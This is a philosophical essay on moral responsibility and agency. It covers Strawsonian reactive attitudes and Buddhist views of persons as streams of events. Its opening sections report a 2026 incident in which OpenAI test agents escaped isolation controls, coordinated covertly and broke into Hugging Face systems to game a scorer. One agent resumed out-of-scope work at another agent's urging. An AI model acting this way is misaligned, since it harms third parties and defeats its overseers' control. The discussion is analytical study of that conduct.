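# Moral responsibility and agency in humans and AI systems

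## What responsibility, agency and process mean

People are morally responsible for what they did when others may fittingly praise or blame them for it. Agency is the capacity to act. The two subjects belong together because blame normally goes to somebody who did something and whom others can ask why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, philosophers for a long time mostly discussed responsibility as part of the problem of free will, the worry that nobody acts freely if every act has prior causes. Another worry is whether there is anybody to act freely at all. Some philosophers describe a person as a stream of events, and some writers on technology describe an AI system as the product of social and technical processes. Under either description, it is hard to find someone to blame.

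### One intrusion, two descriptions

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, called the episode a "warning shot" and said that highly capable AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

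Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of these outside investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. "Agent" here is the engineers' word for a running copy of a model with a task and some tools. Using the word this way doesn't settle whether the copies are agents in the philosophers' sense, let alone whether they are fit targets for blame.

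Describing the episode as something the agents did means explaining it by their beliefs and aims. Many of them had tasks with no solution but still wanted the automated scorer to pass them, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers explains much of what they did. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing, and the days they spent on it make no sense without that belief. Some agents refused to take part, one of them calling what it saw "clearly unethical". Another agent objected that the work lay outside its task and paused, then carried on when a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

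The same events can also be described without attributing beliefs to anyone. During a training run that fed into the main model, complicated cheating became more frequent and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what happened later. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it puts around its public products, and without a kind of monitoring that it later estimated would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. An internal team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the significance of this was not clear to the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning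 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put this side of the story in its headline.

The two accounts raise different questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further. These are questions people ask about a suspect. METR also wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause, which is closer to what an engineer asks about a collapsed bridge. The outside team worked almost entirely on the first kind of question. Its brief did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's planned remedies, so its findings are good evidence of what the agents did but little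 evidence of what caused it.

Both accounts can be true, and OpenAI gives both in one document. The process account still includes people, who chose the tasks, left the monitoring off and failed to pass on a warning. Those people could also be described as stages in a process, but then the account would include nobody to question.

### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" covers several relations. Philosophers still disagree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports, about what sets moral responsibility apart from its neighbours. Much of the confusion about AI comes from sliding between these:

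- *Causal responsibility* is having brought an outcome about. A sleepwalker who knocks over a candle is causally responsible for the fire, and nothing follows about blame.
- *Attributability* is the sense in which an act expresses the agent's own character or commitments. A man who sneers at a waiter's accent shows a contempt that is his.
- *Answerability* is being open to the demand to give reasons. A doctor who prescribes an unusual dose owes her patient an explanation, and a good one may be the end of the matter.
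- *Accountability* is being open to demands, blame, sanction or duties of repair. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at his phone has the cyclist's anger coming, and owes an apology and a new bicycle.
- *Liability* is a legal duty to bear a cost or penalty, and it may hold without fault. Under a strict rule a baker pays the customer whom a bad loaf made ill, even if she took every care.

In the July case, the models are causally responsible, and so are the people who trained them, the people who set up the test and whoever wrote the unsolvable tasks.

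Attributability is harder to establish, because OpenAI found afterwards that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on this test can drop more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This weakens the case for attributing the intrusion to something settled in the model, since we expect character to be more stable. It doesn't defeat the case, because people also behave very differently under different orders and in different company, and we don't usually conclude that they have no character.

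*Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that builds on the work of the philosopher Gary Watson, separates answerability from liability. It argues that whoever calls a person to answer must consider what that person is capable of now, as well as at the time of the deed, and must be ready to listen to the answer. A human suspect rarely loses the capacity to answer between those two times, although dementia can take it away. The agents of July lost it within days. Wijk and colleagues report that the runs of all the central coordinators they identified had ended by the morning of 12 July, more than a week before OpenAI connected its models with the intrusion. What remained was a record of their reasoning, which an investigator can learn a great deal from but cannot question.

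Responsibility can also be backward-looking, concerning who was at fault for something that has happened, or forward-looking, concerning what someone has a duty to do from now on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing gives the example of a woman who sees someone drowning. She has a responsibility to attempt a rescue, and if she refuses, others may blame her. The duty and the blame both fall on her, but a person can have one without the other. A new safety manager, for example, takes on duties because of an accident that happened before she joined, though she bears no blame for it. After the July intrusion, OpenAI set a forward-looking rule that, for the most severe alerts, on-call staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Assigning that duty does not require first deciding who was at fault for the intrusion.

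### What makes something an agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins with a broad definition of an agent as a being with the capacity to act. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a fuller account of what this capacity consists of in a 2011 book on group agency. They set three conditions, which *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. As List later restated them in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of its goals and in line with its representations. In List's example, someone believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes there.

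List and Pettit's first example of an agent was a robot, which Pettit (2023) describes in *Five elements of group agency*. The robot's one goal is to keep the objects on a table upright. Its receptors scan the table for any glass, cup or bottle lying on its side. When it detects one, it uses wheels, grips and levers to stand the object up, adjusting its movements to the object's size, shape, distance and direction. So a change in the surroundings changes the robot's internal state, and that state steers its movements towards the goal. Either step can go wrong. The robot may misjudge whether a bottle has fallen because the light is bad, or it may detect the bottle correctly but knock it off the edge of the table.

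Pettit denies that a sunflower is an agent, even though it reliably turns towards the sun. It pursues something like a goal, but it only has to cope with changes in the angle of the light. An agent pursues its goal across more varied circumstances. Pettit leaves it to intuition how much more varied they must be, so there is no sharp line between the sunflower and the simplest agents. This vagueness matters little for a person or a dog, since both are clearly agents.

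The definition does not mention consciousness, feeling or free will, and it applies whatever the agent is made of. List counts firms, states, animals and some machines as agents. He also distinguishes being an agent from being easy to interpret as one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that if people can usefully and extensively predict something's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, that is enough to make it an intentional system. For List, such success is good evidence that a system meets the three conditions, but it does not make the system meet them. The scorer story, which includes a false belief, predicts and explains the agents' behaviour in July well. On Dennett's test, that goes a long way towards settling whether they were agents. On List's view, one would still want to know whether anything inside the system represented how things were.

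Something can clearly be an agent without being a proper target of blame. If the robot knocks a glass to the floor, its owner may swear at it, but it would be strange to feel wronged. A *moral agent* is an agent that can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and so can be a proper target of blame or praise. List describes this as the capacity to make judgments about what is right or permissible and respond to them appropriately, and he adds that a responsible party also needs relevant knowledge and control. On his account, animals other than humans are agents but not moral agents. A hurricane is neither, and it is not to blame for the damage it does, even if no one else is.

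Pettit calls a being "conversable" if one can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. The hurricane is not conversable because, as a physical process, it responds only to causes. This test is hard to apply to the agents in the July transcripts. One agent declined, calling the activity "clearly unethical". Another noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised and kept going. We cannot tell from the transcripts alone whether either agent recognised a moral reason or just produced the kind of sentence that people write when they recognise one.

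### Two claims about processes

A process is something that unfolds over time through stages, such as a fire, a vote or a computation. Process ontology is the view that processes or events are basic and that lasting things, including persons, are patterns in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Philosophy* calls the rival view substance metaphysics. On that view, the basic things are what they are at any instant, and change is something that happens to them.

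Process philosophers accept that there are stable things, and explain their stability as the regular behaviour of many interacting processes. The old illustration is the river of Heraclitus, the Greek thinker whom historians usually credit with founding the approach. The water changes from moment to moment, but the river is the same because the pattern of flow persists. Someone who thinks this way about persons can still use their names, as people do with rivers, but gives a different account of what a name refers to.

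The claim that at bottom there are only processes is metaphysical. It is easy to confuse with the explanatory claim that a social or technical process best explains a particular harm. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports as contributing factors. The investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any single person, because each failing might have been harmless without the others. Writers on technology call this the problem of many hands.

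Someone can fully accept that explanation and still believe that engineers and nurses are substances rather than processes. Process ontology doesn't favour explanations of this kind either. A philosopher who takes persons to be patterns of events can say that a poisoning happened because the poisoner wanted the inheritance, without mentioning social processes.

The two claims also affect accountability differently. If the metaphysical claim undermines blame, it does so for everybody, the careful surgeon as much as the drunk one, so no one in particular can use it as an excuse. The explanatory claim is about a particular case, so it needs evidence, may be wrong about that case, and can clear one person while implicating another. In the Therac-25 case, many of those involved could have acted differently, so a good process explanation may leave much of the blame in place and only make it hard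 to decide how much each person deserves. OpenAI's account of how training shaped its model is also an explanatory claim, and a guarded one. It doesn't support the view that there are no agents anywhere, or even the narrower view that there were none in July.

*Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's description of responsibility as a "triadic relationship", in which someone is responsible to others for something. Two of the three are easy to identify in the July case. Hugging Face is among those with a complaint, and the complaint is about the intrusion. But describing the case as a process may leave out the someone who is responsible, which raises the question of what then happens to accountability.

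## The case that responsibility requires an agent

A process account leaves out the responsible party, but that matters little unless accountability requires one. The best-known case that it does comes from the philosopher Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). Strawson was trying to settle a dispute about determinism, and later writers drew the argument about agents from what he said.

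Determinism is roughly the claim that everything that happens has prior causes that make it inevitable. *Philosophy* (2016), a free Open University course, illustrates the worry that this undermines blame. A group of friends find five pounds in the street and trust one of them to take it to a charity shop, which is next door to an off-licence. She seems free to choose, and if she buys wine instead, the others will rightly blame her. But if earlier states of her brain made the purchase inevitable, it is unclear what they are blaming her for.

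The people Strawson called optimists thought that determinism was no threat to blame, because blame regulates behaviour in useful ways whether or not determinism is true. His pessimists replied that people must deserve the blame they get, and that nobody deserves it without a kind of freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson agreed with the optimists about determinism but thought they had left out something vital. In *Accountability (II)*, an exposition whose earlier version Strawson endorsed, Bennett (2008) explains that they had left out the feelings involved in blame. Someone who scolds purely to improve behaviour can do it cheerfully, whereas someone indignant at cruelty feels something like hostility towards the cruel person. Bennett adds that optimists who would replace blame with useful pressure never propose replacing gratitude with useful encouragement, though their reasoning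 applies equally to both.

### Resentment and what removes it

Strawson starts from how much people mind what others think of them. If a man treads on a woman's hand by accident while trying to help her, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt, but she will resent the contempt in a way that she won't resent the accident. Similarly, she will be grateful for a benefit he meant her to have in a way that she won't be for a lucky side effect of his plans.

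Resentment and gratitude are reactive attitudes because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show. Similarly, a bystander feels indignation on behalf of the person wronged, and the wrongdoer may feel guilty. In ordinary people these attitudes go together. Someone who resented every slight to himself but was never indignant for anyone else would be a kind of "moral solipsist".

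Two kinds of plea can remove resentment. "He didn't see your hand" and "he was pushed" are *excuses*. They show that the injury did not express ill will, but leave the person open to resentment on other occasions. "He's only a child" and a plea of severe mental illness are *exemptions*. They allow that the person may have meant to do it, but suggest that he is not a fit target for resentment at all, or not yet. "He wasn't himself", said of a man under great strain, works as a temporary exemption.

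When we accept that someone is exempt, we move from the participant attitude towards the objective attitude. We then see him as a case for treatment, training or management, or perhaps just something to avoid. We may still fear him, pity him or even love him in some ways, but we can't resent or forgive him. As Strawson puts it, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". OpenAI's rule about pausing activity after a severe alert fits this attitude, since it guards against the models without reproaching them.

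The two attitudes can mix. A parent who punishes a small child is partly training her and partly rehearsing the kind of blame she will understand later. People can also take the objective attitude toward an ordinary adult, as a matter of policy, out of curiosity, or for relief from a difficult relationship, though Strawson doubts that anyone can keep this up for long.

### Why determinism would not exempt everybody

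Strawson argues that the truth of determinism would not oblige people to take the objective attitude to everyone, all the time. Determinism would not give everyone an excuse, because it does not imply that nobody knows what they are doing, or that everyone who ever caused an injury was pushed. A world in which no injury showed ill will would, he says, be a world of universal goodwill, which is not the same as a deterministic world. He also argues, very briefly, that determinism could not exempt everyone, because exemptions are for the abnormal and no consistent theory can imply that everyone is abnormal.

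We sometimes take an objective attitude to ordinary people for a short time, viewing them without resentment or gratitude. Strawson finds it practically inconceivable that we could do this permanently, because being in a human relationship partly consists in being open to these reactive attitudes. He adds that people take the objective attitude to a deranged man because he cannot take part in ordinary relationships, not because they have concluded that causes determine his behaviour. If determinism is true, causes determine everyone's behaviour, so this could not be what sets him apart. And if people could choose whether to keep the reactive attitudes, it would be rational to decide by weighing the gains and losses to human life, whether or not determinism is true.

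The remark about abnormality is the weak step. Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, objects that it confuses abnormality with incapacity. Everyone could be blind, even though not everyone could be shorter than average. So if the deranged man is exempt because of something he cannot do, a sceptic may ask whether determinism shows that nobody can do it. Answering requires saying what the capacity is, and Russell finds only scattered hints in Strawson: a sense of reality, openness to reasoning, some moral feeling, and an awareness of one's own conduct in terms of conscious purposes.

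### Blame as a demand

Strawson had said that resentment and indignation rest on a demand for reasonable regard. Gary Watson treated blame as a form of moral address and argued that such a demand is intelligible only if its target can understand it. R. Jay Wallace described this capacity more fully. Russell reports it under the name "normative competence", which consists of the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control one's behaviour by them. Wallace argues that determinism takes away neither power.

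Stephen Darwall, in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, argues that ideas such as obligation, rights and responsibility all involve a distinctive kind of reason, which he calls second-personal. Miller's *“Freedom and Resentment” and Consequentialism*, which disputes Darwall's use of Strawson, describes Darwall's best-known example, in which a man is standing on a woman's foot. Her pain gives him a reason to move, but it gives everyone else a reason to relieve it too, and he is special only because he can do so most easily. When she demands that he get off, she gives him a second-personal reason.

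The reason a demand gives someone to comply depends on the authority of the person making it. In *The Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall gives the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the private disobeys, he in some sense wrongs the sergeant, whatever good or harm the push-ups would have done. Someone who receives a valid demand is answerable to whoever made it, if not for complying then at least for considering it. Darwall also points out in *Bipolar Obligation* that an address must have an addressee, even if only an implicit one.

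These points combine into an argument. Each premise below comes with someone who would reject it.

1. Holding someone accountable for a wrong means, at least in part, blaming them. Optimists such as Moritz Schlick deny this, since for them it means applying whatever pressure will improve behaviour. So do philosophers who would respond to wrongdoing without blame.
2. Blame makes a demand of its target: to show others reasonable regard, and to answer for failing to. Someone who takes blame to be a verdict that needs no audience will deny this. Private blame is familiar, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and Watson himself observed that people blame the dead.
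3. A demand makes sense only if its target can grasp it and comply with it. Anyone who thinks a monstrous person is blameworthy even though moral demands mean nothing to him will deny this.
4. Only a moral agent can grasp a moral demand and comply with it. This is close to true by definition, but someone who describes persons as streams of events may say that the grasping and complying happen without anybody who does them.
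5. So it makes sense to hold someone accountable for a wrong only if they are a moral agent.

A defender of the view that blame involves a demand can account for private blame by saying that resentment may carry an unspoken demand, just as an unposted letter still has an addressee. Blaming the dead is harder to explain. Perhaps it is enough that the dead person could have understood the demand when they acted, but then blame can continue after an answer has become impossible.

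Watson also worried about the monstrous person, and discussed Robert Harris, a serial killer who refused to live by any of the norms other people share. If moral demands meant nothing to Harris, the argument exempts him along with infants. Robert H. Wallace (not the Wallace of normative competence) counts this as one of two damning problems for Strawson's theory. McGeer, in *P. F. Strawson’s Consequentialism*, replies that refusing a demand is not obviously the same as being unable to meet it. She also doesn't require the person blamed to comply immediately. A man who gets defensively indignant when blamed has already shown that he knows what kind of exchange he is in. She thinks it is enough that others can bring a person to care about such demands, and that they should hold Harris responsible partly to develop a capacity he may barely have. This keeps Harris open to blame, but it makes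 the capacity harder to test for, because his failure to respond so far doesn't show that he never could.

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only what blame presupposes, not that anything meets the presupposition. Prayer presupposes someone who can hear it, but the fact that people pray doesn't prove that anyone can. A Buddhist who thinks that resentment rests on a mistake about persons could accept all four premises and conclude that nobody should resent anybody. To infer from the practice of blame that moral agents exist, one would need to add that the practice is not a mistake. Darwall's version does not independently support that added premise. He defines valid demands, authority, second-personal reasons and accountability in terms of one another, so someone who doubts one of them has the same reason to doubt the rest.

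Helen Steward, a philosopher of action, proposes a weaker requirement: being an agent is necessary, though not sufficient, for being morally responsible for anything. She finds this very plausible and does not argue for it, but she does argue that agency could not exist if determinism were true. If she is right about both, determinism threatens responsibility after all, in a way that Strawson's treatment of excuses and exemptions does not address. Strawson assumed that people in a deterministic world would still decide things and know what they were doing, whereas on Steward's view there would be no agents to decide anything.

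### Whether the argument only describes feelings

Strawson relies heavily on what people cannot help feeling, and it is fair to ask how this could show what they ought to feel. Allais, who wants to defend him, acknowledges in *Freedom and Forgiveness* that human nature might include responses that rest on false beliefs. Russell separates being prone to resentment from being right to resent someone on a given occasion. If hidden manipulators controlled everybody, people might remain as prone to resentment as ever but be wrong to feel it every time. Similarly, people's inability to stop resenting something that is not an agent would not make it one.

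Hieronymi (2020), in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, thinks this criticism is aimed at the wrong argument. Strawson twice accuses his opponent of some kind of contradiction, which would be an odd charge if he were only saying that people can't give up their feelings. She also denies that he is making the purely conceptual point that nobody can question a whole practice in terms the practice itself supplies. She thinks his argument rests on a view of what moral demands and moral relationships are.

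One way to fill in this picture is to suppose that people base their demands on what ordinary people can do. It would then be contradictory to claim that people in general lack the capacity the demands require, and Strawson's quick remark about abnormality would look much less like a mistake. This seems a good answer to someone who worries about determinism. It helps less against someone who says that there are no persons of the kind the demands assume, because a standard based on ordinary people already assumes that such persons exist.

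McGeer answers the question about justification by describing what blame does. She reads Strawson as a sophisticated consequentialist, someone who judges the practice at least partly by its results, and cites the end of the lecture, where he allows that the optimist's view is right once radically modified. She admits that few others read him this way. Resentment is a reaction to what someone did, but it also tends to persist until the wrongdoer responds suitably. The victim resents, the wrongdoer explains or apologises, and the victim may forgive. McGeer thinks that such exchanges develop and support people's capacity to act as moral agents. Even angry blame is a compliment, because people who blame a wrongdoer show him that they think he can do better.

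McGeer's reading fits poorly with Strawson's statement that the whole framework of attitudes "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". But as a defence of blame, it has the advantage that evidence could count against it. Resentment would lose its support if it made nobody better at living with others, and it may well do more good between friends than in a prison. Her defence also still requires an agent, because the exchange needs someone who can take part in it.

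Bennett treats "should we try to get rid of reactive feelings?" as a practical question, and finds in Strawson the answer that a life without them would be barely conceivable and wholly repellent. Russell reports doubts about how bleak it would be. Love and friendship may not be reactive attitudes, in which case people could give up resentment without treating one another as patients. That would make accountability in the sense of premise 1 easier to abandon, but it wouldn't show that such accountability doesn't require an agent.

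### Blaming storms and compasses

People also blame things that are plainly not agents. A sailor blames a faulty compass for a shipwreck, and a man may curse the wind for blowing down his fence. If this is ordinary blame, then blame does not presuppose an agent. According to Bennett, however, blaming the compass only means holding it causally responsible, while blame in the stronger sense is a reproach, which requires believing that its object is a person.

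The claim that only agents can be blamed risks being true merely by definition, if anything aimed at a non-agent doesn't count as real blame. But people also behave differently when they blame an agent. A man who curses the wind doesn't wonder whether it meant to harm him or wait for an apology, and he may feel a little silly afterwards. His neighbour, who believes that a god sent the wind, may well wonder whether the god meant harm and wait for an apology, because she thinks there is an agent to blame.

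*The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility* (Beglin, 2024) gives a clearer example, in which a disease is about to kill everyone who treats a certain man as an equal and leave him among people who despise him. The disease threatens his standing as badly as any bigot could. He may dread it, but he can't intelligibly resent it, because a disease makes no judgements and has no outlook. By contrast, indignation is apt towards a racist politician whose speech against immigrants backfires and wins them more support, even though he has improved their position. In both cases, whether resentment is apt depends on the stance someone takes, and the harm done is a poor guide to it. This settles the case of the compass, but not that of a machine that can produce an apology on request, where the question is whether any stance lies behind the words.

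### What participants take each other to be

Beglin's main objection is that Strawson says far too little about the participant attitude. Strawson calls it involvement in a human relationship. But the parents of a newborn are deeply involved with her, and their attitude of caring for her and shaping her is closer to the objective attitude. Without an account of what participants take each other to be, it is hard to say whether they take each other to be agents.

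Beglin builds one account from Hieronymi's work on resentment, without claiming that she would accept it. On this account, other people matter because what they do strengthens or weakens the values that actually hold in a community. If enough people disregard someone, then in one sense she no longer counts, and resentment is a protest against that threat. Whether someone is a fit target for resentment then depends mostly on their position in society. Children are exempt because others have already marked them as dependants, whose contempt changes little. This account would undercut the claim that a target must be able to grasp a demand. But the examples of the disease and the failed speech both count against the account, since they show that resentment doesn't always match social effects.

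The philosopher Lawrence Stern proposed another account in 1974, on which participants are open to changing each other's minds. Beglin objects that people who resent someone are often certain that the other person was in the wrong. Beglin recalls quarrelling with his sister about whose turn it was to wash the dishes. He cared what she thought of him but never supposed that she might have a point.

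Beglin proposes that participants relate to one another as *normative interlocutors*, people who work out together what will matter in their shared life. For example, Fabiana is about to marry Matt and wants to keep her surname, but he wants her to take his. If he gives in because he has a headache and is tired of the subject, she keeps her name but doesn't get what she wanted, which was for him to see that her independence matters. A button that changed his opinion would not give her this either. Beglin thinks something similar happens when a driver honks at a stranger who has cut in front of her. She wants the other driver to acknowledge that her safety matters more than his hurry.

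The proposal probably fits couples better than motorists, who may honk mostly out of fright. Still, it supplies what Strawson left out in a way that supports the claim that responsibility requires an agent, because only something with its own outlook can give or withhold the recognition Fabiana wants. The proposal leaves open what a thing needs to have an outlook, and whether whatever has one must be more than a connected series of thoughts and decisions.

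## Persons as streams of events: Buddhist and reductionist views

Many Buddhist philosophers hold that a person is only a connected series of bodily and mental events, but that people are still responsible for what they do. The Buddha taught both that there is no self and that there is karma, the law by which good and bad deeds bring good and bad results to whoever did them, in this life or a later one. Critics in India thought these teachings were incompatible. In *Karma, Moral Responsibility, and Buddhist Ethics*, Finnigan (2022) explains their objection that without selves, there seems to be nobody to do the deeds or receive the results, so morality has nothing to apply to.

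Buddhists deny that there is a permanent, unchanging self that owns a person's thoughts and performs their actions. When they analyse a person, they find only passing items of five kinds: matter, feelings, recognitions, dispositions and moments of consciousness. They also have a practical reason for giving up the self, since they think that attachment to it is a main cause of suffering. They can still accept that people perform deeds, because the Buddha identified karma with volition, and volitions are among the passing items. A discourse that Repetti uses as an epigraph in *Buddhist Perspectives on Free Will* accepts both action and retribution, but adds that "there is no agent that passes from one set of momentary elements into another".

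### The chariot and the mango thief

*The Questions of King Milinda*, a text from about the first century, is a dialogue between the monk Nāgasena and a king better known as Menander of Bactria. Nāgasena tells the king that "Nāgasena" is only a name and refers to no person. The king replies that in that case nobody accepts the offerings people bring, nobody practises self-discipline, and a man who killed Nāgasena would not be a murderer. Coseru, in *Reasons and Conscious Persons*, thinks this reply deserves more attention than it gets.

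Nāgasena asks how the king travelled, and the king says he came by chariot. But neither the axle nor the wheels are the chariot, and the king cannot point to a chariot apart from the parts. "Chariot" is a convenient word for parts arranged so that they carry people. "Nāgasena" is likewise a convenient word for a collection of bodily and mental events.

This explains what a person is at one moment, but the king was also worried about deeds and their results, which come at different times. The dialogue addresses this worry with another story, in which a man steals mangoes and pleads that they were not the owner's, because the owner planted a different mango from the ones he picked. The plea fails because the mangoes he picked grew from the one the owner planted. No mango lasted from the planting to the theft, but the owner's claim extended to the mangoes that grew from the first. Finnigan applies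 the same reasoning to the thief, who can't escape blame by saying that yesterday's thief no longer exists, because the events that make him up today came from the events that made him up yesterday.

The story's appeal to causal dependence answers the excuse only in part, because the theft also depended on the owner's having planted a tree, and nobody would blame the owner. Carpenter describes a narrower link in *The Sāṁmitīyas and the Case of the Missing Who*. Each bundle of events in a person's life is a close causal descendant of the one before, and the person is the whole process. An act is mine if the intention behind it arose in this process and not in another. This account also answers an old charge against the Buddhists, that they would punish Yajñadatta for what Devadatta did (these are stock names, like Tom and Harry). That charge rests on the view that each momentary bundle is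 a separate person, which Buddhists don't hold.

### Two kinds of truth

Nāgasena holds both that there is no person and that the thief is guilty, which seems inconsistent. The fourth-century philosopher Vasubandhu wrote the classic statement of Abhidharma, a tradition that tried to systematize the Buddha's teachings. He distinguishes what exists ultimately from what exists only by convention. A thing exists only by convention if the idea of it no longer applies once it is broken into parts, as with a pot or a person. Only simple, momentary things exist ultimately, such as a particular instance of wetness or pain.

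*Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* adopts the contemporary philosopher Mark Siderits's definitions of two kinds of truth. A statement is *ultimately true* if and only if it corresponds to the facts and neither asserts nor presupposes that any conceptual fiction exists. A statement is *conventionally true* if and only if it uses such fictions and people who act on it can generally expect to succeed. "Devadatta stole the mangoes" is conventionally true, because people who believe it will recover the fruit and know to watch Devadatta in future. It isn't ultimately true, because it presupposes that Devadatta exists, and on this view a person is a conceptual fiction.

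The main Buddhist argument that wholes are fictions is a dilemma. A chariot can't be identical with its parts, since it is one thing and they are many. But if it is distinct from them, it seems to contribute nothing, because it gets all its properties from them. This argument is more convincing for chariots than for people. Trenton Merricks, who denies that there are statues, makes an exception for human beings because he thinks that being conscious lets them cause things that their parts do not. Siderits replies that nobody has explained how a whole could have such an influence.

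For Siderits, persons and their responsibility are real at the conventional level, and the convention is justified by the harm it prevents. Someone who thinks of the old woman she will become as herself looks after her health, and someone who expects others to punish him for a crime may decide not to commit it. Siderits treats free will the same way. Causes may determine every event at the ultimate level, while freedom belongs to the conventional way of talking about persons. Problems arise only from mixing the two ways of talking. Siderits writes of wholes and parts that "we cannot talk about both in the same breath", and a thief would make this mistake if he argued that there are ultimately no persons and so no thieves.

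### The earthquake and the arsonist

Carpenter's *Ethics without Justice* begins with two families. An earthquake destroys the first family's house and everything in it while they are safe elsewhere. The second family, also safely away, loses just as much when racists burn their house down and enjoy doing it. Most people think that the second family, unlike the first, has been wronged, and that the fitting response includes indignation as well as dismay.

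Carpenter points out that earthquakes, like arsonists still at large, may strike again, so that risk alone does not make the second family worse off. If there is an extra harm, it must lie in what the arsonists did to the family's standing.

The Buddhist monk Śāntideva urges people not to be angry with those who harm them. Nobody is angry with bile, he writes, although it causes great pain, so why be angry with people, whom conditions also provoke? A man beaten with a stick is angry with his attacker rather than the stick, but hatred drives the attacker just as the attacker drives the stick, so it would make more sense to hate the hatred. Carpenter thinks Śāntideva means what he says in these verses, though some readers treat them as exercises for calming down. On her reading, he has removed the "special" kind of cause that anger looks for, since malice doesn't choose to exist any more than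 a fault line does.

None of this implies that people should treat the two disasters alike. Reducing deaths from earthquakes requires looking at buildings, while reducing racist attacks requires looking at what produces and sustains racist hatred. In her essay on the Sāṁmitīyas, Carpenter compares an assault with an injury from a falling branch. A rotten branch will fall whether or not anyone resents it, so holding the tree accountable is pointless. But people form their intentions partly in response to how others treat them. Holding people responsible is a way of influencing those intentions, though Carpenter adds that we are probably wrong to think painful punishment is a good way to do it.

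Śāntideva considers the objection that his argument also eliminates the person who is supposed to give up anger, asking who averts what. Carpenter answers that if there are no separate agents, there are no separate victims either. Everything is both a cause and an effect, and people divide events into doers and sufferers for their own purposes. They do so correctly when it helps to remove suffering.

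Śāntideva also tells the victim that his own past deeds impelled his attackers, and that he has ruined them, since they will go to hell for it. Carpenter admits that this looks like an orgy of victim-blaming, but argues that seeing oneself as part of the cause frees one from resentment and shows what one can change. This might help someone brooding over an old quarrel. Telling the second family that they helped cause the fire would more likely add to their misery. If it did, the claim would be incorrect by Carpenter's own standard, but only for that reason. Most people think the claim would be false even if it made the family feel better.

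Carpenter acknowledges the other drawback. Another Buddhist philosopher, Candrakīrti, asked whether wrath removes the harm that provoked it, and she concedes that the question has force only if injustice is not itself a harm. She cites Jan Philipp Reemtsma, who wrote after being kidnapped that punishing the criminal shows a community's solidarity with the victim and so welcomes the victim back. A community could show some of that solidarity by rebuilding the family's house, but showing it would be harder if no one ever told the family that they had been wronged.

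Charles Goodman goes further than Siderits. In *Resentment and Reality* (2002) he takes the Buddhist to be a hard determinist, someone who thinks that causes determine everything and that this rules out moral responsibility. On that view, the second family has no more ground for resentment than the first, though others may still stop the arsonists from doing it again. Finnigan calls giving up moral responsibility extreme and inconsistent with the Buddhist tradition, whose followers never doubted that people get what their deeds deserve. The historical point is fair, but it doesn't show that Goodman is wrong.

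Goodman has since made a more practical suggestion, that ordinary people should hold themselves, but not others, responsible for immoral acts, and hold others, but not themselves, responsible for good ones. He was modifying a proposal by Daniel Breyer, who holds that accepting responsibility is justified because it motivates people to end suffering. Under Goodman's rule, the arsonists should blame themselves, and the family needn't blame them. The rule would probably make people kinder, but it would be hard to apply in court because the people who most need to blame themselves are often the least willing to do so.

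If conventional truths are those that reliably lead to successful practice, whether anyone deserves resentment depends partly on the effects of resentment. McGeer claims that it helps people become better moral agents, which, if correct, would support Siderits's willingness to keep our practices. But if resentment mostly leads to more resentment, as Śāntideva thought, even the conventional case for it fails.

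### Doing without persons, or keeping them

Reductionists usually compare persons to nations, which exist but are nothing over and above people living together in certain ways on a territory. Witches, by contrast, never existed, and there were only persecuted women. Monima Chadha, in *Eliminating Selves and Persons* (2021), reads Vasubandhu's tradition as giving up persons as well as selves. This revision is meant to reduce suffering and would require people to reconsider practices such as praise, blame and compensation. Chadha presents it as an alternative worth taking seriously but does not argue that people should adopt it.

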